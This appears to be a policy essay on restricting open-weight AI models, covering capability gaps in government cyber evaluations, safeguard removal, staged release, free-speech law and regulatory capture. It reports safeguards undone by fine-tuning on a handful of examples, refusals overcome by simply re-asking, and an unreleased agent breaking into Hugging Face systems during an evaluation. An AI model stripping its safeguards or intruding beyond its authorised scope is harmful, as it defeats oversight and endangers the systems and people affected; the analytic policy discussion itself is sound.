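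*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, makes this case most fully. It adds that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. The report acknowledges that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse by July 2025, but it does not treat this as evidence of safety, because models' abilities were growing so quickly that waiting for clear harm "could be a costly mistake".

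This is a good argument for acting before a disaster, but it is less helpful in deciding when to act, since a regulator could make it about any model at any time. Gladstone's example tiers would have kept a model like GPT-3.5 private, and much stronger models have circulated since without a known catastrophe. Delay also causes losses that nobody recovers, such as the research that outsiders would have done in the meantime.

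The NTIA expected open models to show similar abilities to leading closed ones within months or years. Officials can therefore test a closed model now to learn what an open one will soon be able to do, before the open one is released. This weakens the claim that proof must come too late, provided the gap between the two is long enough and somebody has the authority to act in that time.

### How far open models trail closed ones

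Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. Newer estimates come from Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI published its first public analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026.

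| Published | Source | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall | 4 months on average since January |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months, against 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

The methods differ, so small changes from row to row mean little. Open models seem to have stayed a few months behind closed ones while both improved greatly. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI said in July that it could not tell whether open models would repeat them. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) partly answered that question in December, reporting that an open model announced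 in October by the Chinese company Moonshot had matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one.

Because open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, opponents of a ban can no longer reassure people that open models are too weak to matter. Supporters have to accept that if one developer keeps its weights closed, another will publish a similar model within months. AISI treats those months as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to repair their systems.

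### What tests and incidents show about misuse

In 2024 nobody could point to an open model that attacked networks competently, but by July 2026 AISI could. Its test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Zhipu's open model GLM 5.2 got as far as a closed Anthropic model from November 2025, and its attempt cost less, at an estimated $46 compared with about $85.

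*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM 5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access. It was much weaker at writing exploits, the code that turns a known flaw into a break-in. When tested on 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choosing, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

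These results are less reassuring than they look because the evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, while customers get those models with the safeguards on. A criminal therefore chooses between an open model that helps and a stronger closed one that may refuse, or whose provider may report the request or block the account. The open model can increase what that person can do even though it is months behind. The evaluators did not test the guarded versions, so the size of the difference is unknown. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

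Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a survey of research by experts from many countries, cited analyses that found many open models adapted for harmful tasks or stripped of their safeguards. These analyses show that people modify the models, but not how much harm they then do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and said the concern was determined attackers.

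In the most publicised incident of July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI agent, whose weights were private, broke into systems at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, during an evaluation. According to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), Hugging Face said it had used GLM 5.2 in its defence. The Decoder also credited open models with helping to fend off the attack. This is only one case, but it supports the claim that open weights help defenders, and it shows that keeping weights private does not prevent every accident.

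The NTIA's finding on biological weapons is also dated, though the newer evidence is less direct. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic flagged its Opus 4 model as potentially high-risk in this area. That May, an update of DeepSeek's open R1 model scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Such benchmarks do not measure weapons knowledge, so the comparison shows only that the two companies applied very different standards. Özcan and colleagues also cite reviews by the RAND Corporation and the US National Academies, which agreed that making a biological weapon still took considerable expertise.

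The objectors' claim that the evidence is thin is now much weaker for cyberattacks and somewhat weaker for biology. They can still say that nobody has measured the marginal risk as Kapoor and colleagues proposed, because the tests measure what a model can do, not how many more attacks result from publishing its weights.

### Whether safeguards survive publication

Advocates said in 2024 that users could train safeguards away, and nothing since has contradicted them. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that would take almost as much work to remove as training the model again. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, researchers had recently undone such safeguards by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that as few as ten examples, unrelated to the dangerous subject, were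 enough to undo some of the best ones.

Many of these methods rely on "unlearning", which aims to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model. If ten unrelated examples bring the knowledge back, the training only made it harder to reach without deleting it, which helps to explain why these methods fail. Another proposal is to encrypt part of the model so that it runs only with a key from an authorised party, but nobody has demonstrated this on the largest models.

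Attackers often need none of this. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less to recover. ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from both the text Kimi K3.1 Pro learned from and the exercises it practised on, while keeping general programming skill. The model still went on to match Anthropic's June model on AISI's simulated attacks. The filtering may have weakened it, but nobody can tell without an unfiltered version to compare. Programming skill, which no developer wants to remove, probably carries over to breaking programs.

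### Kimi K3 and a ban in one country

In 2024, the argument that open weights would be available from abroad anyway was partly a forecast. GitHub could point to government-supported teams in China and the United Arab Emirates that had published models with more than 100 billion parameters, but five of the seven open developers the NTIA named were American, so a US ban would have removed much of the supply. It might also have slowed foreign developers who built on American weights, an effect the NTIA listed among the possible advantages of restrictions. Objectors also had a precedent in encryption software. Chilson and Whitehair recalled that the government restricted its export in the 1990s and then gave up, partly because strong encryption was widely available abroad.

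By the summer of 2026 the forecast had largely come true. AISI chose GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as the open models likely to lead in hacking ability. Both were Chinese, as was Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July. Moonshot later published the model's weights, as TechInformed confirmed. An American ban on publishing weights could not have stopped Moonshot or Zhipu.

*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes how some people in the United States responded by discussing a ban on Chinese models. American companies, meanwhile, defended open weights in an industry letter. A ban on using the models differs from a ban on publishing them, and it has a different flaw. It would bind American companies and universities, which mostly obey the law, but not foreign developers or criminals. The *Sputnik* commentary made this point and added that the rest of the world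 could still download the files.

The advocates' premise that American law could keep dangerous weights out of circulation is therefore much weaker than it was, but it still partly holds. An American company might one day want to publish a model well ahead of every open one, and stopping that release would make a difference while the lead lasted. Foreign supply also depends on decisions that could change. According to the commentary, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips in violation of US export controls. If the accusation is true, American policy already influences what Chinese companies can train.

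China could also change course. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing has not settled whether to restrict them. In July, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a final answer, but in the same speech he asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. It is unclear how such rules would apply to a general-purpose model that anyone can download.

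Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This self-imposed limit resembles a marginal-risk test with a lenient baseline. Because closed models are ahead, Moonshot can publish the most dangerous open model in the world and stay within the limit. By AISI's measurements, it did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open model to reach that level.

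### Releasing weights in stages

Some proposals fall between a ban and free publication and would widen access gradually. In a comment that the NTIA quoted, Anthony Barrett suggested that developers first offer a model through their own servers, wait long enough to see whether serious harm emerges, and publish the weights only once they are confident that the risks are under control. This would produce some evidence before publication, which is irreversible. The lack of such evidence was the main gap in the NTIA's plan.

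Özcan and colleagues would tie how open a model is to how much safety its developer can demonstrate. Most models would stay open. A model above a set danger threshold but valuable to science would go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank share patient records. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights. Government institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biology. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

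Developers would probably find this easier to accept than Gladstone's plan or CAIP's permits, because openness remains the normal outcome. But the scheme has practical problems. A trial on the developer's servers reveals little about what people will do after removing the safeguards, so testers would have to remove them too. Vetted researchers can also leak the weights. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, released in March 2023, as proof that limits on who can hold the weights are hard to enforce. And if the top tier is compulsory, it is still a ban for the models in it, so the same disagreements about evidence would arise over where to set the thresholds.

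Moonshot already releases its models in two stages, though very short ones. It offered Kimi K3 on its own servers first and scheduled the release of the weights for eleven days later. The British and American evaluators published their findings on the seventh day, which left four days to act on them before the weights were due. Moonshot planned the same interval for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

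## Free speech and government power

Good evidence that a model is dangerous would not settle whether the US government may stop someone from publishing it. The First Amendment to the Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and several objectors argued that publishing weights is speech. Some of them also objected to how much power CAIP's bill, the RAAIA, would have given a new agency. Critics often combined the two complaints, but they are separate. An agency can have too much power over something that is not speech, and licensing books would be unconstitutional even if the agency doing it had limited powers and was closely supervised.

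### Why a permit might be a prior restraint

Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before publication, than of punishment afterwards, because the public never hears what the government has blocked. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said national security was at stake.

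Will Duffield of the Cato Institute applied the term to the RAAIA in April 2024. His charge holds only if publishing weights counts as speech, the permit requirement applies before publication, and the government's reasons fall short of what courts demand. Nobody disputes the timing, but Duffield's post asserted the other two points without arguing for them. Mowshowitz complained that critics who call every bill unconstitutional do little to help identify the bills that are, and he wanted them to attach probabilities to their claims.

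The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) had made the argument two weeks earlier in its comments to the NTIA. It thought a court would probably treat any licence requirement for publishing weights as a prior restraint, which the government would have a heavy burden to justify, though CDT was much less sure that weights are speech.

### What the encryption cases decided

Both sides rely on lawsuits from the 1990s, when the government restricted the export of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had devised an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to share it. He needed the State Department's permission, which it refused for both his academic paper and his source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Other software usually turns source code into object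 code, a string of ones and zeros that a computer can run.

Bernstein sued, represented by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. In 1996 a district court ruled that the First Amendment protected the source code, and reasoned that object code was protected language too. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed about source code but expressly left object code out of its ruling. The judges wrote that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, and that courts would certainly examine a licence requirement for publishing equations as a prior restraint.

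The Ninth Circuit withdrew the appeals ruling so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. Rozenshtein (2024), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the State Department settled with Bernstein before they could rule. The EFF has called the case "a landmark case that resulted in establishing code as speech". Rozenshtein thinks this claims far too much. On his reading, the judges who did rule decided only that something written in code can still be speech.

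Two other appeals courts agreed that code can be speech, but their rulings left room for the government to restrict its publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. The court considered the export rules to be aimed at what the software does, not what it expresses, so it applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to pass than strict scrutiny. The government still had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them directly. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment covered a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it.

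### Whether weights are like source code

None of these cases involved a neural network. To show how weights differ from source code, Rozenshtein prints both for a toy model. Anyone with a basic knowledge of the programming language Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't interpret the weights, which are a list of numbers that runs to billions in a real model. He argues that people use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights mainly instruct a machine.

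Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, in which several legal scholars defend California's SB 1047 on constitutional grounds, points out that nobody writes a model's weights. When the Supreme Court decides whether conduct counts as communication, it asks whether someone intends a particular message and whether the audience is likely to understand it. Raw weights would fail both tests. Better tools for interpreting weights would probably not help the objectors much, since scientists also examine rocks and cells, which nobody calls speech.

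An objector could reply that handing over the weights is the best way to teach someone about a model. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Rozenshtein quotes at length, answered this kind of argument in his criticism of *Junger*. Kerr wrote that the best way to explain a new padlock is to let someone take it apart, but that this doesn't make padlocks speech. By the same logic, robbing a bank would be protected because it teaches people how to rob banks.

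Chilson and Whitehair rely on the 1996 district court ruling, which compared object code to the paper roll of a player piano. The roll contains music even though its holes direct an instrument and no musician needs to read them. They argue that weights likewise direct the software that runs a model. Quoting the court, they add that recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are speech even though they are purely functional.

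This is the best argument that the weights themselves are speech, but it rests on a trial court's reasoning about object code, which the appeals court declined to adopt. The comparison is also imperfect because a person composed the tune on the roll, while a model's weights are produced by training and its developers cannot explain what most of them mean.

CDT gave arguments for and against protecting weights as speech. It likened them to a huge database that only a machine can read, which might count against protection because earlier courts had stressed that at least some people could read source code. But weights also reflect the patterns in an enormous amount of human writing and imagery, and users can generate a vast range of expression from them. CDT suggested that weights may, for these reasons, deserve more protection than encryption code.

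CDT and Rozenshtein also disagree about the precedents. CDT cites *Corley* as holding that object code can be expressive, while Rozenshtein says courts have wisely avoided repeating the 1996 ruling on that point. CDT quotes *Corley*'s point that a novel written in ones and zeros would be as much a novel as one in English. That seems right, but a novelist would have meant such a novel as a message, so the example does little to show that weights are expressive.

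Rozenshtein distinguishes weights from scientific data. Raw seismograph output is also unreadable, and restricting its publication would look like censorship, but he argues that people mostly use weights to run a model and seldom as a description of anything. He allows that someone might post weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win if it had an important reason for restricting publication that was unrelated to the message.

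Newer work has mostly treated sharing weights as conduct rather than speech. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) argue for this view on the grounds that weights are predominantly functional and that nobody uses them as a medium of human communication. They treat a model's output as a separate question, in which they think listeners' rights matter.

### The rights of people who use a model

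The objectors have a better argument if they start with the user, because the Supreme Court has held many times that Americans have a right to receive information. Barthold, of the think tank TechFreedom, uses those decisions in *AI + 1A* (2026) to argue that the First Amendment protects what AI systems produce, even without a human speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a rule that let the government hold back a Chinese magazine until the addressee returned a postcard confirming that he wanted it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court would not let a city hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would stock fewer books and the public would lose access to the rest.

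Barthold also compares AI companies to newspaper editors. He considers the companies' choices of training data and guardrails expressive. Paradis (2024) had raised a related point after *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court extended the protection of editorial judgment to social-media companies' decisions about what to show.

Barthold writes about outputs, but part of his argument also applies to weights. Under the RAAIA, an American would have needed a permit to possess the weights of a high-concern model, including one published in China, which is somewhat like having to send in the postcard in *Lamont*. He also thinks people have a right to use a language model in the privacy of their homes, and someone who has the weights can do that without a company handling the conversation.

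Rozenshtein had partly anticipated this argument. He accepts that a restriction on weights could violate users' rights, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game even if its object code is not speech. But he argues that most people use models through a company's servers and do not need the weights. This is a good answer for ordinary users, but a weaker one for people who want help that the companies refuse to give, or who cannot send their data to anyone else.

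Courts have not even decided whether model outputs are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide, and a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. The judge wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The parties later settled. Barthold thinks the judge was plainly wrong. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that models have no intentions, so their outputs are not speech and users have no speech right to receive them.

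Salib, a legal scholar, denies that model outputs are protected speech, but points out that the First Amendment also applies, less strictly, when the government regulates tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. The users' argument for open weights partly holds on Salib's view, but fails if Atkinson and colleagues are right.

### What the government would have to prove

The outcome depends heavily on how a court classifies the act of publishing weights.

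| Publishing weights is | Support for this view | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, and the permit is a prior restraint | *Bernstein*, though the appeals opinion has no legal force | Reasons strong enough to meet a heavy burden, plus objective criteria, deadlines and quick access to a court |
| Conduct that is partly expressive | *Junger* and *Corley* on source code | An important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, real harms, and no more restriction than the aim requires |
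| Conduct only | Rozenshtein; Trevino and Nikolich | Very little, unless the rule also burdens the rights of users |

The scholars writing in Lawfare thought a safety law like SB 1047 would survive even the middle test. They compared it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies while it lasts. But they expected a court to strike down rules under which officials rejected safety certifications without reading them, or deliberately set standards that nobody could meet. The RAAIA came closer to such rules than SB 1047 did. The California bill would have blocked an open release only if the developer could not certify that the model was reasonably safe, while no open release could have met some of the RAAIA's criteria, such as a plan to shut the system down. CAIP could have answered that the inability to shut down a dangerous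 model is the very risk that criterion addressed.

The dispute over evidence also matters legally under intermediate scrutiny. In 2024, when the NTIA found the evidence insufficient, the government would have struggled to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural". The hacking tests of 2026 would make that easier. However, *Junger* also requires a rule to reduce the harm directly, which has become harder to show now that people can download comparable models from China.

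If a court used the strictest test, the RAAIA's procedures would matter. The bill had a 60-day target for decisions and a route to the courts, which are two of the three safeguards CDT recommended for any licensing scheme. It lacked the third, which was clear and objective criteria. Officials would have scored an applicant's "reputation" and "willingness" to carry out its plans, along with the plans themselves. Mowshowitz took this to mean that a company could follow every rule and still have no right to a permit. He worried that officials could use the scoring to turn away newcomers or Elon Musk.

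Duffield was probably right about what would happen to the permit if weights are speech. But he was wrong to treat it as obvious that they are, because most legal scholars who have examined weights closely think they are not.

The speech objection is much stronger against Gladstone's suggestion that the government might explore blocking the publication of research on more efficient training. No one disputes that a research paper is speech. A district court rejected the State Department's refusal to let Bernstein share his paper, and Rozenshtein excludes academic research from his argument about weights.

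A court could also uphold a ban that is bad policy. Rozenshtein generally supports open models, and in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma criticize policymakers for treating openness as all or nothing. Governments once restricted narrow kinds of open-source software, such as strong encryption, but never came close to outlawing open source itself. The three write that some AI proposals would in practice rule out the open release of certain advanced models.

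CDT ranked licensing as the government's most constitutionally risky option. It ranked transparency requirements lower, although they can count as compelled speech. Courts are more lenient when the government makes a business disclose plain facts. CDT advised caution about requiring disclosures before a model's release, since officials could use them to press a developer not to publish.

### Emergency powers and the limits on review

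Even if every court had agreed that weights are not speech, the government's power over AI companies would still have been an issue. Under the RAAIA, the President could have declared an emergency lasting up to a year, or longer if Congress agreed, over an AI-related risk to national security. During that time the government could have suspended permits, seized weights, restricted access to hardware, stopped all frontier AI work, and taken any other lawful action that the agency's Administrator thought necessary against an imminent major risk.

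Mowshowitz dislikes states of emergency, but asked critics what they would want a President to do on learning that an AI system was about to cause a catastrophe. He did not think waiting for Congress to pass a law was a serious answer. He believed Presidents can already stop an AI project in practice, and preferred that the law grant this power rather than have a government use it illegally and justify it later. This is a reasonable defence of some emergency power, but a weaker defence of the open-ended final item. The powers would also have been less effective against open models, because officials could seize the developer's copy but not the thousands of others.

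Neil Chilson first criticised the bill in an April 2024 social-media post about its section on who could overrule the agency. He said six paragraphs were an attempt to get around any check from Congress or the courts. Mowshowitz had used Google's Gemini model to summarise that section, and went back to read it after seeing the post.

The Congressional Review Act normally delays major new rules for 60 days so that Congress can consider rejecting them. One paragraph would have let the Administrator skip the delay when a major security risk required it. Congress could still have rejected the rule afterwards, and Mowshowitz found this acceptable.

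Once Congress rejects a rule, an agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form. The RAAIA would have treated a rule as different if it changed at least one important threshold or consequence by 20 percent. If Congress had rejected a rule that classed models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more as high-concern, the agency could have issued a stricter version with a threshold of 8×10^24. By invoking a security risk, it could also have put the new version into force at once, leaving Congress to start over. Mowshowitz called this "clearly shenanigans" and wanted the provision removed. He suggested instead that the agency should flag any rule resembling a rejected one, so that Congress could quickly reject it again.

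Under the major questions doctrine, judges sometimes strike down an agency's rule because they doubt that Congress meant to delegate so large a decision. The RAAIA stated that Congress did mean to delegate such decisions, and directed courts to interpret the law broadly. Mowshowitz disliked the wording but saw little alternative, because he did not expect Congress to keep up with the technology.

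The other paragraph protected rules that tightened the definitions or scoring criteria for frontier AI. A court could not have weakened or set aside such a rule without "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the Administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. Rules that loosened the criteria had no such protection. Mowshowitz was uneasy about this paragraph but thought the two exceptions left courts enough room.

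That seems generous, because the first exception requires a developer to prove that something is safe, which may be impossible for a new kind of model. If publishing weights is speech, this requirement also conflicts with the Constitution, which puts the burden of proof on the government. Congress cannot move that burden to the developer by passing a law.

### The severability clause

Most large laws have a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court finds part of it unconstitutional. The RAAIA's version began with a warning that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. If striking an unconstitutional part would leave the law ineffective, the clause asked courts to amend that part instead, so as to reduce major risks "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution". Matt Mittelsteadt, the policy analyst who first drew attention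 to the clause, paraphrased it as "AI is too scary to follow the constitution".

The paraphrase is unfair, since the clause told courts to stay within the Constitution. Mowshowitz went further and called the clause good law. His example was the Supreme Court's 2012 decision to uphold the insurance requirement in President Obama's health-care law as a tax. If the justices had decided that it was not a tax, he would have liked them to be able to turn it into one, with Congress free to object later. He admitted that American courts do not normally have this power and that he might be misunderstanding something.

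The objection to his view is that rewriting a law means choosing between policies, which is Congress's job. If a court had found the weights permit too vague, it would have had to invent the missing criteria. Judges would more likely have refused, so the clause was probably ineffective and hurt CAIP more in public than it could have in court.

### Chilson's article and CAIP's reply

Chilson expanded his criticism in Reason in the summer of 2024. He called the emergency powers "dictatorial" and described guards removing people from buildings and the Administrator enlisting the FBI. He also described a registry under which giving away a single high-performance chip without the right form would be a crime. He added that the agency would be funded by its own fines and fees, which gave it a reason to impose more of them. Green-Lowe, CAIP's director, called the article "deeply misleading" and disputed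 three points.

The first was weather forecasting, which Chilson had listed among the uses the agency would govern. Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. According to Mowshowitz, the bill only let weather forecasters use its short "fast-track" form, so Green-Lowe overstated his case. But the burden would have been light, and the bill would initially have placed no duties on smaller weather models. Chilson's phrase "from weather forecasting to weapons" was misleading about the bill's main target.

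The bill's permits applied only to high-concern systems, so Chilson was too broad in claiming that open source projects would have to track all their users and make sure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe's answer about fees and fair treatment did not address tracking. The bill seems to have been unclear, since Mowshowitz could not tell whether "customers" meant everyone who used a model or only the companies that deployed it, and hoped it meant the companies.

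Chilson and Green-Lowe also disagreed about how long the Administrator could shut down the frontier AI industry without the President's approval. Chilson said six months, while Green-Lowe said two. Mowshowitz's summary does not settle the dispute, because it gives the one-year limit on a presidential emergency but no limit for the Administrator acting alone. By either account, one official could have halted an industry for at least two months, which Green-Lowe defended as "a reasonable precaution for true AI emergencies".

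Green-Lowe's short letter did not respond to the most serious charges, which were about courts and Congress. Chilson exaggerated there too when he wrote that the bill attempted to exempt the Administrator from the Congressional Review Act. The bill waived the Act's waiting period but left Congress's power to reject rules in place. But he was right that the bill made rules easier to tighten than to loosen, and the 20 percent provision would have let the agency wear Congress down.

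Unlike readers who thought the bill gave the agency too much power, Jules Robins thought some of the checks on the agency were too strong. Robins, who answered Mowshowitz's request for other people to read the bill, was "hugely positive" about it. Robins also saw potential for overreach, but doubted that any framework could handle such uncertain risks without that potential.

### Government power over AI in 2026

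Two years later, the government restricted access to AI models without the RAAIA. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI stating that nothing in the relevant section authorised a mandatory licence for releasing new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law, the kind of law Bernstein and Junger had challenged, against Anthropic. It ordered the company to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, as Rozenshtein (2026) described in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the order removed the models from public use. The think tank argued that the administration's actions together amounted to a licensing regime.

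The episode supports Mowshowitz's view that the government could already stop an AI system. It also gives some support to Chilson, because officials abruptly used a broad power days after disclaiming a narrower one. A law that defined the grounds, time limits and appeals might have restrained them more than the existing rules did, although the RAAIA was a poor model for such a law.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, was narrower than the RAAIA, which would have allowed a moratorium on the whole industry because of a risk. Under the 2026 bill, a cabinet secretary would have to determine, after consulting other officials, that a defined type of incident had occurred. The secretary could then order the company concerned to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

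## The charge of regulatory capture

Objectors who disliked the powers of a permit agency also objected to what they called regulatory capture. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models private, so a rule against publishing weights would barely affect them and might rid them of competitors who give similar models away. Some prominent objectors concluded that the big labs were driving the campaign for restrictions. Others thought the labs would profit from it even if they weren't behind it.

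### Where the idea comes from

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which operates mainly for its benefit. The paper is now the standard reference for "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase there. He reasoned that companies seldom ask the government for cash, because every new firm in the industry would claim a share. They would rather control who may enter. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since its creation in 1938. Companies also want rules against substitutes, as butter producers do against margarine, and an open-weight model is a substitute for a closed one.

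Stigler's most detailed example was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The public had a reason to want limits because heavy trucks damaged roads, and the railways had one because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Road damage can hardly explain that difference. Comparing the states, Stigler found that public and private interests had both shaped the rules. Limits were looser where the roads were good, where farmers owned many trucks, and where railway journeys were long enough that trucks were less of a threat.

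Stigler's general claim was too strong. A fiftieth-anniversary retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the paper's first weakness. Stigler allowed that governments sometimes thrust regulation upon an industry, as with heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he treated such cases as exceptions. The economist Sam Peltzman later gave a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule can make people healthier or safer on balance and still weaken competition. For example, large companies can bear the expense of proving that a new drug is safe and effective far better than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to close or sell up.

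In 1983 Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* how such rules win support. While reviewing proposed federal rules in the 1970s, he had been surprised to find that industry representatives didn't always oppose the costly ones, and were occasionally afraid that he would get rid of them. His example was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, which two groups support without needing to conspire. Baptists lobby for these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they can sell more illegal liquor while the bars are shut.

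In Yandle's theory, bootleggers can profit from restrictions on alcohol sales that Baptists sincerely support, but those profits don't show that alcohol is harmless. People who use the theory against AI regulation often miss both points.

### Three different accusations

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture may mean any of three things:

1. **Invented fear.** Companies made up or exaggerated the dangers of AI to get rules that suit them.
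2. **Borrowed fear.** Other people are sincerely afraid, and companies use their fear to get those rules.
3. **Later capture.** Any agency that licenses AI will come to serve the largest companies, whoever designed it and whatever they intended.

Critics who say AI companies invented the fear behind these proposals need evidence that the companies were dishonest, while those who say the companies exploited existing fear need only show that they lobbied for rules that would help them. Other critics predict that the companies would later capture the regulatory agency, which could happen even if every company had opposed it.

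In May 2023, at the first big Senate hearing on AI after the release of ChatGPT, Senator Josh Hawley predicted that an AI agency would later be captured by industry. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", as Techyes reported. He wanted to let people sue AI companies instead. Gladstone and CAIP later proposed both liability and licensing.

The venture investor Marc Andreessen mostly accused the heads of AI companies of exploiting a fear that other people sincerely held. In June that year, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) set Yandle's story in the Prohibition of the 1920s and cast these executives as the bootleggers. Andreessen wrote that they wanted a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open source. The Baptists were people who truly believed that AI might destroy humanity. He compared this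 to Dodd-Frank, which reformers supported to tame the big banks and which, he argued, the big banks took over.

Andreessen then stretched Yandle's theory to say that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. Yandle's bootleggers profit from the effects of the law, while a researcher's salary usually doesn't depend on whether Congress passes one. By Andreessen's test, almost any professional campaigner would be a bootlegger, including those his own firm pays to oppose regulation. He did add that questioning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments should be answered on their merits.

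In a podcast the following month, Marc Andreessen said that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel" and were lobbying against open source as well as start-ups. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate A.I.*, reported that his firm would not say which companies he meant, and noted that he sat on Meta's board. The firm, a16z, later repeated the argument in *The Precautionary Empire*, this time mainly against advocacy groups, which it described as a mixture of idealists and opportunists.

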